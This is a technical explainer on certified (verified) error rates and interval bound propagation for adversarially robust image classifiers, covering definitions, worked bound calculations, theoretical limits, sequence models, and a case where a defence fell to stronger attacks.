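# Measuring verified error with interval bound propagation: what certified error rates do and do not guarantee

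## What a verified error rate measures

A verified error rate measures a neural network that sorts inputs, usually images, into classes. It is the share of test inputs for which nobody has proved that the network answers correctly under every small change to the input. Papers also call it certified error, and many report its complement, certified accuracy, which is 100% minus the verified error. The rate is used in the study of adversarial robustness, a network's resistance to inputs altered to fool it. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the way to obtain such proofs that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single image.

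A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane and frog. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The classifier turns these into ten scores, called logits, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Tiny changes to the input can change that prediction. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic case, in which faint noise added to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier answer "gibbon", though a person still sees a panda. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

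The weakness is severe in networks not trained to resist it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 16.66% of the test images. When an attack program could shift each colour value by about 3% of its range, the network misclassified all of them.

### The epsilon ball and the property to prove

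A proof needs an exact meaning for "small change". The usual choice is a limit, epsilon, on how far any single number in the input may move. The allowed inputs around an image $x$ then form the set

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon \ \text{for every coordinate } j\},$$

known as the epsilon ball, or more fully the $\ell_\infty$ ball. Despite the name it is a box with sides of length $2\epsilon$. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. An epsilon of 8/255 therefore lets every value move by up to eight of the original steps, all 3,072 of them at once and each in its own direction. Counting whole steps only, that is 17 choices per value and $17^{3072}$ pictures, a number with about 3,780 digits. Nobody can check them one by one.

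An epsilon value means little without the scale of the pixel values. Gowal and colleagues left one competing method out of their main comparison because its developers had normalized the images differently, so the epsilons did not match. The customary epsilon also depends on the dataset. On MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, researchers use values from 0.1 to 0.4. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) restricts the ball to that range. A proof over the full ball also covers the restricted one, because the full ball contains it.

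Now let $y$ be the true class and $z_i(x')$ the logit of class $i$ at the altered input $x'$. The margin over a rival class $i$ is $z_y(x') - z_i(x')$, and the network is right at $x'$ when every margin is positive. With ten classes there are nine margins. The property to prove is that all of them stay positive over the whole ball:

$$\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \ \min_{i \ne y} \ \big( z_y(x') - z_i(x') \big) > 0.$$

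If this holds, no attack confined to the ball can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. Mangal and colleagues instead call a network robust at $x$ when its prediction is constant over the ball, whether or not that prediction is correct. They then count only the images on which the network is both robust and correct, which gives the same score.

Both versions assume that the correct label is the same everywhere in the ball. That seems safe for photographs at 8/255, but it must fail at an epsilon of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey.

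### Four error rates and their order

This set-up gives four error rates, each a share of the same test set. Clean error is the share of images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. Attack error also includes images for which a given attack found a misclassified point in the ball. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point, repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the network's loss, and moves back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. True robust error includes every image whose ball contains a misclassified point, whether or not anyone has found it. Verified error includes every image for which there is no proof that the network classifies all points in the ball correctly.

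The order of the four follows from which images each rate includes. Any image that counts towards clean error also counts towards attack error, by definition. Any image in the attack error also belongs in the true robust error, because the original image and every point that the attack returns lie inside the ball. And if a ball contains a misclassified point, the property above is false for that image, so a verifier that proves only true statements cannot have proved it. Hence

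$$\text{clean} \le \text{attack} \le \text{true robust} \le \text{verified}.$$

Researchers measure the first, second and fourth of these. They usually infer the third, and only as a range between attack error and verified error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) describes the same range in terms of accuracy, with attacks overestimating robustness and certificates underestimating it. A better attack raises the lower end of the error range and a better verifier lowers the upper end, without any change to the network.

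In a few cases all four numbers are available. Tjeng and colleagues built a verifier that determined, for some small MNIST networks, whether each test digit had an adversarial example. One of these networks had 4,804 hidden units, and at an epsilon of 0.4 its clean error was 26.13%, its attack error under PGD 39.22% and its true robust error 48.98%. The best earlier upper bound had been 62.49%. Of the 10,000 test images, PGD had missed 976 that had adversarial examples, and the older method had failed to prove 1,351 that were robust. With the same architecture at an epsilon of 0.1, the four numbers were much closer together, at 1.89%, 4.11%, 4.38% and 5.82%. These are old results on very small networks, but they show that both the attack error and the verified upper bound can be far from the true robust error.

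### Proved, refuted, undecided

For each image, a verifier can prove the property, refute it by finding a point in the ball that the network misclassifies, or stop without doing either, which leaves the image undecided.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof when the property is false, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that is true. *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, describes a sound verifier as having no false positives and a complete one as having no false negatives. The last inequality in the chain, true robust error ≤ verified error, requires only soundness, while completeness affects how wide the bracket is.

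IBP is sound but incomplete. It works with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every output the network can reach and usually many that it cannot. If all margins are positive on this larger set, they are positive for every output the network can reach. If some margin is negative, there may be a real adversarial example, or the margin may be negative only at outputs the network cannot reach. IBP cannot distinguish these cases.

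Complete verifiers avoid this ambiguity, but verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that hard instances often cannot be solved within a reasonable computing budget. Researchers therefore set a time limit, and Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier then behaves like an incomplete one. On one MNIST network, with a limit of 20 minutes per image, their own verifier could only place the true robust error between 14.36% and 30.81%. An earlier incomplete verifier had proved robustness for 372 of the images on which theirs ran out of time.

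Undecided images must count as errors for the verified error to be an upper bound on the true robust error. Suppose a verifier proves 60 out of 100 images robust, refutes 20 and leaves 20 undecided. The true robust error is then between 20% and 40%, and the verified error is 40%. Dropping the undecided images would give 20 out of 80, or 25%, which the true robust error could easily exceed.

Some papers exclude queries that time out. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on finding circuits inside networks, does this in its robustness statistics, with a limit of 45 seconds per query. In its main results, timeouts made up 1% of cases on MNIST and 5% on TaxiNet. Excluding them may be fair for comparing two ways of finding circuits, but it does not yield a verified error rate. Gowal and colleagues, by contrast, gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, fell back on a relaxation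 when time ran out, and counted the image as attackable if the relaxation also failed.

### One row from 2018, image by image

The best-known CIFAR-10 result in the paper by Gowal and colleagues is for an epsilon of 8/255. Their IBP-trained network had a clean error of 50.51%, an attack error of 65.23% and a verified error of 67.96%. The test set has 10,000 images, so 0.01% of it is one image.

| Images | What happened | Error rate so far |
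|---|---|---|
| 5,051 | Wrong without any alteration | 50.51% (clean) |
| 1,472 | Right as they stood, but PGD found an adversarial example | 65.23% (attack) |
| 273 | Neither broken by PGD nor proved | 67.96% (verified) |
| 3,204 | Proved correct over the whole ball | |

The true robust error of this network is between 65.23% and 67.96%. The published figures don't settle whether the network is robust on the 273 images in the gap. The exact solver may have found adversarial examples that PGD missed for some of them, but the paper gives no breakdown. It does show one case of PGD missing an adversarial example, for a handwritten eight. PGD failed to find one in 200 steps from each of ten random starts, but exhaustive search found a perturbation that made the network classify the image as a "two".

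The attack figure, which comes from 200 steps and ten restarts, also depends on how many of each the attack uses. With 20 steps and no restarts, the paper reports 60.1% for its large CIFAR-10 network, which appears to be the same network.

About three quarters of the verified error here (5,051 of 6,796 images) comes from images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. Of the 4,949 images it classifies correctly, 65% are verified as robust. Two networks with the same verified error can have quite different clean errors, which is a good reason to report both.

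The proofs also cover only these 10,000 images. Extending the rate to new images requires a statistical argument, and Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality. For 10,000 images, the inequality puts the rate on new images from the same source within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured rate, with 95% confidence, provided that nobody used the test images to tune the network.

Verified error has changed less than one might expect since the 2018 figures. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, retrained IBP with later refinements and careful tuning and reached a verified error of 64.72% at the same epsilon. The attack error was 64.52%, so only 20 images in 10,000 were neither verified nor successfully attacked. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues reported 64.65% for IBP and similar figures for other current methods.

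A gap this narrow is characteristic of networks trained to be verifiable. Mao and colleagues also tested a network trained on PGD's adversarial examples but not for verifiability. Its attack error was 64.07%, slightly lower than the IBP network's, and its clean error was 21.29%, compared with 51.49% for the IBP network. Its verified error was about 100%, but that figure comes from only the first ten test images. The verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each and proved none robust, though at the network's average rate only three or four of the ten would have survived the attack anyway. Still, the published results only place this network's true robust error somewhere between 64% and nearly 100%. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports a milder form of the same effect in PGD-trained networks, where complete verifiers confirm strong robustness but common incomplete ones fail to certify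 some of the same inputs.

### The trivial baseline

Robustness by itself is easy to achieve. A program that answers "frog" to every image is perfectly robust at any epsilon, and this is easy to prove because its answer never changes. If there are ten equally common classes, all four of its error rates are 90%. With a thousand equally common classes, they are 99.9%.

The baseline for a verified error is the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer, since 100% means only that the verifier proved nothing. Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error of 93.87% on a downscaled version of ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. This means they had proofs for 613 of 10,000 validation images, whereas a constant answer would be right on ten. On CIFAR-10, the same verified error would be worse than the 90% from answering "frog" every time. The PGD-trained network of Mao and colleagues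 also has a higher verified error than a constant answer, even though it classifies 79% of unaltered images correctly and withstands a strong attack on 36%.

Training for provable robustness can lead to the trivial solution of giving every input the same label. Gowal and colleagues had to start with an epsilon of zero and raise it gradually. Without that schedule, their MNIST networks never exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is exactly the share of ones among the MNIST test digits, so those networks very probably labeled every image a one.

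## How interval bound propagation bounds a network's outputs

Any sound verifier can supply the proofs behind a verified error rate. With IBP, each proof is a short piece of arithmetic. An ordinary run of a network computes one number for each unit, while IBP computes two, a lower and an upper bound that hold for every image in the epsilon ball.

### The calculation step by step

Most image classifiers are chains of two kinds of layer. An affine layer, which can be fully connected or convolutional, multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias vector $b$. An activation layer applies one fixed function to each number separately, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. IBP needs a rule for each kind of layer, a starting box and a final check. This section describes the version that Gowal and colleagues use.

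**Input box.** The starting box is the epsilon ball, with centre $\mu = x$, the image, and radius $r = \epsilon$ in every coordinate. If the verifier also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, some ranges get shorter. For example, at an epsilon of 8/255, a black pixel can only range from 0 to 8/255, so its centre and radius are both 4/255.

**Affine layers.** The new centre and radius are

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

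where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. To see why, take a single output, $\sum_j W_{ij}a_j + b_i$. It is largest when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom. Each input then adds $|W_{ij}|\,r_j$ to the value at the centre. The smallest value lies equally far below the centre. For one output of one layer, this range is exact.

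**Activations.** ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never decrease as their input grows, so IBP applies the function to both ends of each range. ReLU turns the range from −1 to 3 into 0 to 3, and the range from −2 to −1 into the single value 0.

After the last layer, every logit has a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$. The worst-case logits use the lower limit for the true class $y$ and the upper limit for every other class. IBP proves the image robust if $l_y > u_i$ for every $i \neq y$.

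Every test image that fails this check counts towards the verified error. For their 2018 CIFAR-10 network, Gowal and colleagues report a verified error of 68.44% with the IBP check alone and 67.96% with the exact solver, a difference of 48 images in 10,000.

Interval bound propagation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, since each affine layer needs two matrix products, $W\mu$ and $|W|r$. Activations are easier to handle using the endpoints of each range, but affine layers would then need four matrix products, so the method switches to centers $\mu$ and radii $r$ for those layers.

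### Why the result is a proof

We can prove by induction over the layers that, for every input $x'$ in the epsilon ball, the values at every layer lie inside the box that IBP computed for that layer.

At the input the claim holds by construction. Now suppose that it holds for the values $a$ going into an affine layer, so that $|a_j - \mu_j| \le r_j$ for every $j$. Then output $i$ differs from its computed centre by

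$$\Big|\sum_j W_{ij}(a_j - \mu_j)\Big| \le \sum_j |W_{ij}|\,r_j = r'_i,$$

which puts it in the new box. For an activation $\sigma$ that never decreases, $l \le a \le u$ implies $\sigma(l) \le \sigma(a) \le \sigma(u)$. The claim therefore carries through to the logits. If $l_y > u_i$, then $z_y(x') \ge l_y > u_i \ge z_i(x')$ for every $x'$ in the ball, and the true class wins everywhere.

The argument holds for boxes of any size, so even very loose bounds are sound. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, wrote the same induction in Lean 4, where a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem is about exact real numbers, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that even intervals with outward rounding can miss the value a computer gets by adding the same terms in a different order.

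### A network worked by hand

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

and three classes. The true class Y has the logit $h_1 + h_2$. Rival A has the logit $h_1 + 0.5$, and rival B always has 1.5. At the input (1, 0) both hidden units equal 1, so the logits are 2, 1.5 and 1.5. The network is right, with a margin of 0.5 over each rival.

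When epsilon is 0.2, $x_1$ runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and $x_2$ from −0.2 to 0.2. Each hidden unit has centre 1 and radius 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so it ranges from 0.6 to 1.4. ReLU does not change these ranges because they are positive. The logit of Y runs from 1.2 to 2.8 and that of A from 1.1 to 1.9, while B stays at 1.5. Y's worst-case margins are 1.2 − 1.9 = −0.7 over A and 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 over B, so the check fails.

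The figure for A is needlessly bad. It combines a lower limit for Y at which $h_1$ is 0.6 with an upper limit for A at which $h_1$ is 1.4, although both logits use the same $h_1$. The remedy is to merge the last affine layer with the subtraction. If $a$ stands for the last hidden values and $W_y$ and $W_i$ for the rows of weights that produce the two logits, then

$$z_y - z_i = (W_y - W_i)\,a + (b_y - b_i).$$

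The margin is an affine function of the hidden units, so the affine rule can bound it in one step. The resulting radius is $|W_y - W_i|\,r$, whereas bounding the two logits separately gives $(|W_y| + |W_i|)\,r$. Merging the logits therefore never loosens the bound, and it tightens the bound when a hidden unit has weights of the same sign in both logits. In this example, the margin over A becomes $h_2 - 0.5$, which is at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The margin over B is $h_1 + h_2 - 1.5$, and its lower bound stays at −0.3 because the logit of B is constant.

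Gowal and colleagues trained networks with and without merging and report that it gave a small but consistent improvement, especially for networks of limited capacity.

Both true minima are 0.1. Inside this ball neither ReLU reaches zero, so $h_1 + h_2$ is just $2x_1$ and the margin over B is $2x_1 - 1.5$. With $x_1$ at 0.8, that is 0.1. The network is robust at an epsilon of 0.2, but IBP cannot prove it even with merging. The same calculation for a general epsilon gives the largest radius that each method can certify:

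| Method | Lowest margin over A | Lowest margin over B | Proof for every ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits bounded separately | 0.5 − 6ε | 0.5 − 4ε | 0.083 |
| Last layer merged | 0.5 − 2ε | 0.5 − 4ε | 0.125 |
| Exact | 0.5 − 2ε | 0.5 − 2ε | 0.25 |

At an epsilon of exactly 0.25 the network does fail, since the input (0.75, 0.25) makes all three logits 1.5.

### The loss of dependency

The −0.3 for rival B comes from setting both hidden units to 0.6. With $x_1$ at 0.8, $h_1$ is 0.6 only if $x_2$ is −0.2, and $h_2$ is 0.6 only if $x_2$ is +0.2, so no input sets both to 0.6. The reachable pairs $(h_1, h_2)$ form a diamond with corners at (0.6, 1), (1, 0.6), (1.4, 1) and (1, 1.4). The IBP box is the square around that diamond, with twice its area, and (0.6, 0.6) is one of its corners.

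A box records a range for each unit but not which values occur together. Even when two units depend on the same input, interval bound propagation therefore bounds later layers as if those units could vary independently. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives perhaps the smallest example, the function $x - x$. It is always 0, but for $x$ between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic returns the range from −1 to 1.

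In the worked network, $x_2$ reaches the margin over B along two paths, with weight +1 through $h_1$ and −1 through $h_2$. These two contributions cancel, but IBP adds their absolute values, which makes the radius too large by $2\epsilon$. The two paths from $x_1$ both have weight +1, so their contributions don't cancel and IBP adds no excess for $x_1$.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, proved the general rule for two affine layers with no activation between them. IBP is exact for every input box if and only if, for each pair of an input and an output, all the paths between them have weights of the same sign (or zero). Under this condition, in a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and no zero weights, the signs of only 199 of the 10,000 input-output effects can be chosen freely.

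The excess depends on how a network computes its function, not only on the function itself. Baader and colleagues compare two ReLU networks with identical outputs, which fall from 1 to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. For that range of inputs, IBP gives output bounds of 0 to 1.5 for one network and the exact bounds of 0 to 1 for the other.

### Growth with depth

The excess can multiply from layer to layer. Suppose that every layer computes the sum and the difference of its two inputs, as the hidden layer above does, with biases large enough to keep every ReLU positive. Two consecutive layers return the original inputs, doubled and shifted by a constant, so the true radius doubles every two layers, while the IBP radius doubles at every layer. After ten layers, the true radius is $32\epsilon$ and the IBP radius is $1{,}024\epsilon$. After twenty, the true radius is $1{,}024\epsilon$ and the IBP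 radius is more than a million $\epsilon$.

For any chain of $L$ affine layers without activations, the two radii are

$$\big|W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)}\big|\,\epsilon \quad \text{(exact)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \big|W^{(L)}\big| \cdots \big|W^{(1)}\big|\,\epsilon \quad \text{(IBP)},$$

with the same $\epsilon$ in every input coordinate. The exact formula multiplies the matrices first, so terms of opposite sign can cancel before anyone takes absolute values. In their 2023 paper, Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius the tightness. It is 1 when IBP is exact and close to 0 when IBP is useless.

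For two layers of random weights, the tightness (here a ratio of average radii) is inversely proportional to the square root of the width. With 500 hidden units it is about 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide. Tightness also falls at least exponentially with depth. For six layers of that width, the paper's bound gives a tightness below 0.0002, so the box is more than 5,000 times too wide. Adding ReLU raises the two-layer tightness by a factor of only about 1.4 in wide networks.

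Those networks are untrained, but ordinary training doesn't remove the problem. Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 on a small CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD attacks at 2/255. Training with IBP can bring tightness close to 1. George and colleagues ran plain IBP on 30 verification problems for fully connected MNIST networks and proved none of them, while linear relaxations, which keep track of some of the shared inputs, proved up to 13.

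### Theorems on the limits of interval analysis

Would a better choice of weights always repair this? There are two well-known theorems on the question, and at first sight they conflict.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in the negative class and 0 in the positive class. A classifier with a single output could be robust at each point for every radius below 1, the radius at which neighbouring balls would meet. The function $1 - |x|$ achieves this, and a network can compute it as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. But for inputs between $-r$ and $r$, each ReLU has the range 0 to $r$, so the IBP lower limit is $1 - 2r$, and IBP proves robustness at the middle point only for radii below 0.5.

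Other networks do better, but no ReLU network of any size or shape lets IBP prove all three points at every radius below 1. Such a network would have to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity its output would be 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove, by induction over the operations in a network, that whenever two different inputs have the same output, there is an interval strictly between them whose IBP bounds include that output. So some interval strictly between −1 and 1 has bounds that include 0. Some ball around 0 with radius below 1 contains this interval. The ball's bounds contain the interval's bounds, so they also include 0, and the proof fails at that radius.

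By contrast, Baader and colleagues proved that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a ReLU network whose IBP limits on every box in the region are within $\delta$ of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box. Their construction cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps on a grid. It clips the output of every slice, so a slice can add no more than its own height to the error, and only four slices can add any error.

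The two results are compatible. For the three points, the theorem of Baader and colleagues guarantees a network that IBP can certify at radius 0.99 and another at 0.999, but no single network works for all radii up to 1. Mirman and colleagues say their theorem explains the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The three-point result seems too weak to support that, because it puts no lower limit on the loss at any fixed radius, and published verified error rates all use a fixed epsilon.

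Their other theorem applies at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. The points lie two units apart on a line, their labels alternate between −1 and 1, and the network must output exactly these labels at the points. For any radius $\alpha$ up to 1, if there are at least $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ points, IBP cannot prove that any such network is robust at all of them. At a radius of 0.5, nine points are enough, even though neighbouring balls are then one unit apart. Yet there is a network with one hidden layer that is truly robust on these points.

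For deeper networks, the obstacle is finding the right weights. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training does not produce a network that is both accurate and provable with IBP, either the network was too small or the optimizer failed. Their theorem gives no training method and no useful limit on network size. The construction needs a grid over the whole input space, and with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, even two cells per axis would make $2^{3072}$ cells. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the existence result to other activation functions. According to Mirman and colleagues, the same paper showed that it is NP-hard to turn an arbitrary network into a form that interval analysis can handle.

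### Sequence models

Text has no pixel values to shift, so the epsilon ball needs a new definition for language models. These models convert each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, its embedding. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, put a separate box around the embedding at every position. The box either has radius epsilon or is the smallest one that contains the embeddings of a word and up to eight near-synonyms. Together, the synonym boxes cover every combination of substitutions in the text, along with many points that correspond to no word.

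Recurrent models read one token at a time and carry a fixed-size state forward. IBP takes a constant amount of computation per token, but each token acts as another layer. The excess width of the bounds, which grows with depth, can therefore grow with the length of the text, depending on how the model updates its state.

In Mamba and similar state-space models, each number in the state follows the rule

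$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and $a_t$ and $u_t$ depend only on the layer's recent inputs. The numbers in the state never mix, so there are no opposite signs to cancel, and the recurrence adds no looseness of its own. If $a_t$ is always 0.9 and each token contributes a radius of 0.01, the total radius stays below 0.1 however long the text is. IBP can still be very loose within each step. On models without certified training, Xie and Alanwar found that its bounds overstated the effect of tiny perturbations by factors from 508 to 178,000. The typical factor stayed roughly level as the context grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens.

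Models that rotate their state behave like the sum-and-difference network. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two state values in which each step computes their sum and difference, multiplies both by 0.6, and adds half of an input of size at most $\epsilon$. The true state never gets further than about $4.7\epsilon$ from zero, but the IBP radius after $t$ steps is $2.5\epsilon(1.2^t - 1)$, which is more than $22{,}000\epsilon$ at step 50. Interval researchers call this the wrapping effect, because each step wraps a rotated box in a larger upright one. Disks avoid this problem because a rotated disk is still a disk. For fixed rotations, they overstate the true radius by a factor of at most $\pi/2$.

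IBP also works poorly on older gated networks (LSTMs and GRUs). In trained models, IBP could not certify the prediction at any radius Xie and Alanwar tried when they perturbed a single token 128 or more positions before the end of the sequence.

For the Mamba-like models, the radius settles at a value that a formula gives directly, so contexts of unlimited length can be certified with a fixed amount of computation. Xie and Alanwar place a passage before a film review and repeat it any number of times, and each copy can be altered differently. One certificate covers every number of copies, including none. On models without certified training, it covered at most 0.5% of reviews, even at an epsilon of $10^{-8}$. A small minGRU-type model, trained with the certificate as part of the loss and a cap on how long the state can persist, reached 83.7% clean accuracy, and the certificate held for 72.2%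 of reviews against synonym substitutions. The certificate applies only to repetitions of the chosen passage. The cap also limits the model's memory, and after 4,096 words of neutral text its state held no detectable trace of the review.

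## The case for trusting certified error over attack results

The bounds from interval bound propagation can be thousands of times too wide, while an attack needs no bounds and runs on any network. Gowal et al. and Mangal et al. still prefer proofs. For years, researchers have published defences that others then broke, a pattern Mangal et al. describe as a cat-and-mouse game. A proof ends this pattern for every image it covers. Attacks may underestimate the error by an unknown amount, which a later attack may reveal. Better verifiers can only lower the verified error, though it may be far too high to begin with.

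### What PGD can miss

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) writes one step of projected gradient descent as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, which grows as the network becomes less confident in the true class $y$. The sign of the gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attack moves every value by $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ then clips any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes only one step. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), it underestimated how vulnerable networks were.

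The paper that proposed PGD, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), reports that runs from 100,000 random starting points in the ball around an image ended with similar losses. This suggested that a network able to resist PGD would probably resist every gradient-based attack. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019) used the same number of starts to show that PGD was not the strongest gradient-based attack. The new attack combined gradients with sound bounds on the network. On three MNIST networks trained on adversarial examples, it achieved an average relative improvement of 47% over PGD.

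Ten runs of PGD can miss an adversarial example that exhaustive search finds. Gowal and colleagues showed this in 2018 with an image of a handwritten eight, using a medium-sized network trained with IBP and an epsilon of 0.1. In their plot of a slice of the epsilon ball, the successful attack sits in a corner. Unless PGD's steps are very small, clipping makes the search bounce between the edges without reaching that corner. The gradient also points elsewhere over much of the ball.

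Tjeng and colleagues measured how often such misses happen by running their exact verifier on one small MNIST architecture, trained separately for each of four values of epsilon. Out of 10,000 digits, PGD missed 27 vulnerable ones at 0.1, 114 at 0.2, 309 at 0.3 and 976 at 0.4. PGD was far more likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the ball.

A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled, because anyone can feed it the altered image and see the wrong answer. If researchers count an image as broken once any attack has broken it, later attacks can raise a given network's attack error but never lower it. A failed attack with 200 steps and ten restarts shows only that the network is right at about 2,000 points in the ball.

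### A defence that passed a standard test

"Ensemble everything everywhere" is a defence that looked strong until it faced a better attack. It gives the network several copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise added, and takes a prediction from each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax then combines these predictions, discounting extreme scores. The defence withstood AutoAttack, a widely used suite of four attacks, on about 62% of CIFAR-10 images at an epsilon of 8/255. It was also encouraging that when an attack could alter a blank image without limit, the result looked like the target class, as often happens with robust networks.

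Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from its official code and attacked it in stages. They used 100 test images and averaged over ten runs.

| Attack on the same CIFAR-10 defence | Attack error |
|---|---|
| None (clean error) | 11.1% |
| AutoAttack | 38.2% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 46.0% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, results transferred | 67.4% |
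| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 72.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 88.7% |
| Best of this and a second tailored attack | 89.1% |

Every row shows results for the same network. Gradient masking had hidden the defence's weakness, because the gradient no longer pointed towards nearby adversarial examples. CrossMax and the random noise both contributed to the masking. The attackers replaced CrossMax with a plain average, found adversarial images for that easier target, and discovered that most of them also fooled the real defence. They used only existing techniques. Against the last attack, the defence is about as accurate as a program that gives every image the same label.

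An existing check would have shown that the original evaluation's attack was unreliable. The check retrains the network's last layer so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then tests whether the attack finds one. The attack passed only 60% of the time.

No sound verifier could have certified an image that the later attacks broke, so for a typical fixed draw of the random noise, any verified error for this defence would have been around 89% or higher, whichever attacks were known at the time. I think this is the best argument for certified error, because it would have been discouraging at publication even though the attack error was not.

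Attack results can also overstate a model's error. In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues had a bug that let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found it. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate script, which works because a successful attack is easy to check.

Zhang and colleagues say that adversarial training, in which a network learns from the adversarial examples that an attack finds, is the only empirical defence that has held up. For networks trained this way, the attack error may be close to the true error. Confirming that requires a proof, which is hard to get for such networks. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2021 competition in which leading verifiers could need five minutes per image to settle up to 80% of the cases on a small network of this kind.

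### A lower limit on accuracy under attack

A theorem by Mangal and colleagues connects proofs about individual test images to a network's performance against an attacker, which the proofs do not establish by themselves. Let $D$ be the distribution of unaltered inputs, and let $F^*(x)$ be the true label of $x$. An adversary is any rule that takes an input and adds a perturbation from the epsilon ball, possibly chosen at random. The rule may use full knowledge of the network $F$.

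Now write $\mathrm{VRA}(F, D)$, for verified robust accuracy, for the probability that the network classifies a random input from $D$ correctly and the verifier certifies it. This is certified accuracy on the whole distribution instead of a test set. The theorem states that

$$\mathrm{VRA}(F, D) \le \mathrm{Acc}(F, D')$$

for every distribution $D'$ that such an adversary can produce from $D$, where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is ordinary accuracy. However the adversary alters the inputs, the network's accuracy cannot fall below its certified accuracy.

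An adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$ from the ball to a randomly drawn input $x$. True labels do not change inside the ball, so the network is right at $x + \delta$ if it predicts the label of $x$. If the network classifies $x$ correctly and the verifier has certified it, no perturbation in the ball can make the prediction wrong. The network's accuracy on perturbed inputs is therefore at least the fraction of unaltered inputs that it classifies correctly and the verifier certifies.

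The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- Any two inputs from $D$ with different true labels lie at least $2\epsilon$ apart.
- The true label is the same everywhere in the epsilon ball around each input from $D$.

The proof uses only the assumption about labels inside the ball, which implies the assumption about distance. If the balls around a cat image and a dog image overlapped, any image in the overlap would have to be labeled both cat and dog. The distance assumption is still useful because researchers can check it on a dataset by measuring how far apart the images are. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that it holds on standard datasets, but it is harder to check whether true labels stay constant inside the ball.

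Accuracy under a set of known attacks gives no such lower limit, and it depends on which attacks existed when somebody ran the test.

### From the test set to new inputs

The theorem concerns the whole distribution, but researchers can only measure certified accuracy on a sample. Hoeffding's inequality connects the two. Each test image scores 1 if the network classifies it correctly and the verifier certifies it, and 0 otherwise. If $\hat p$ is the average score on $n$ independent images and $p$ the true rate, then

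$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the margin of error at 95% confidence:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

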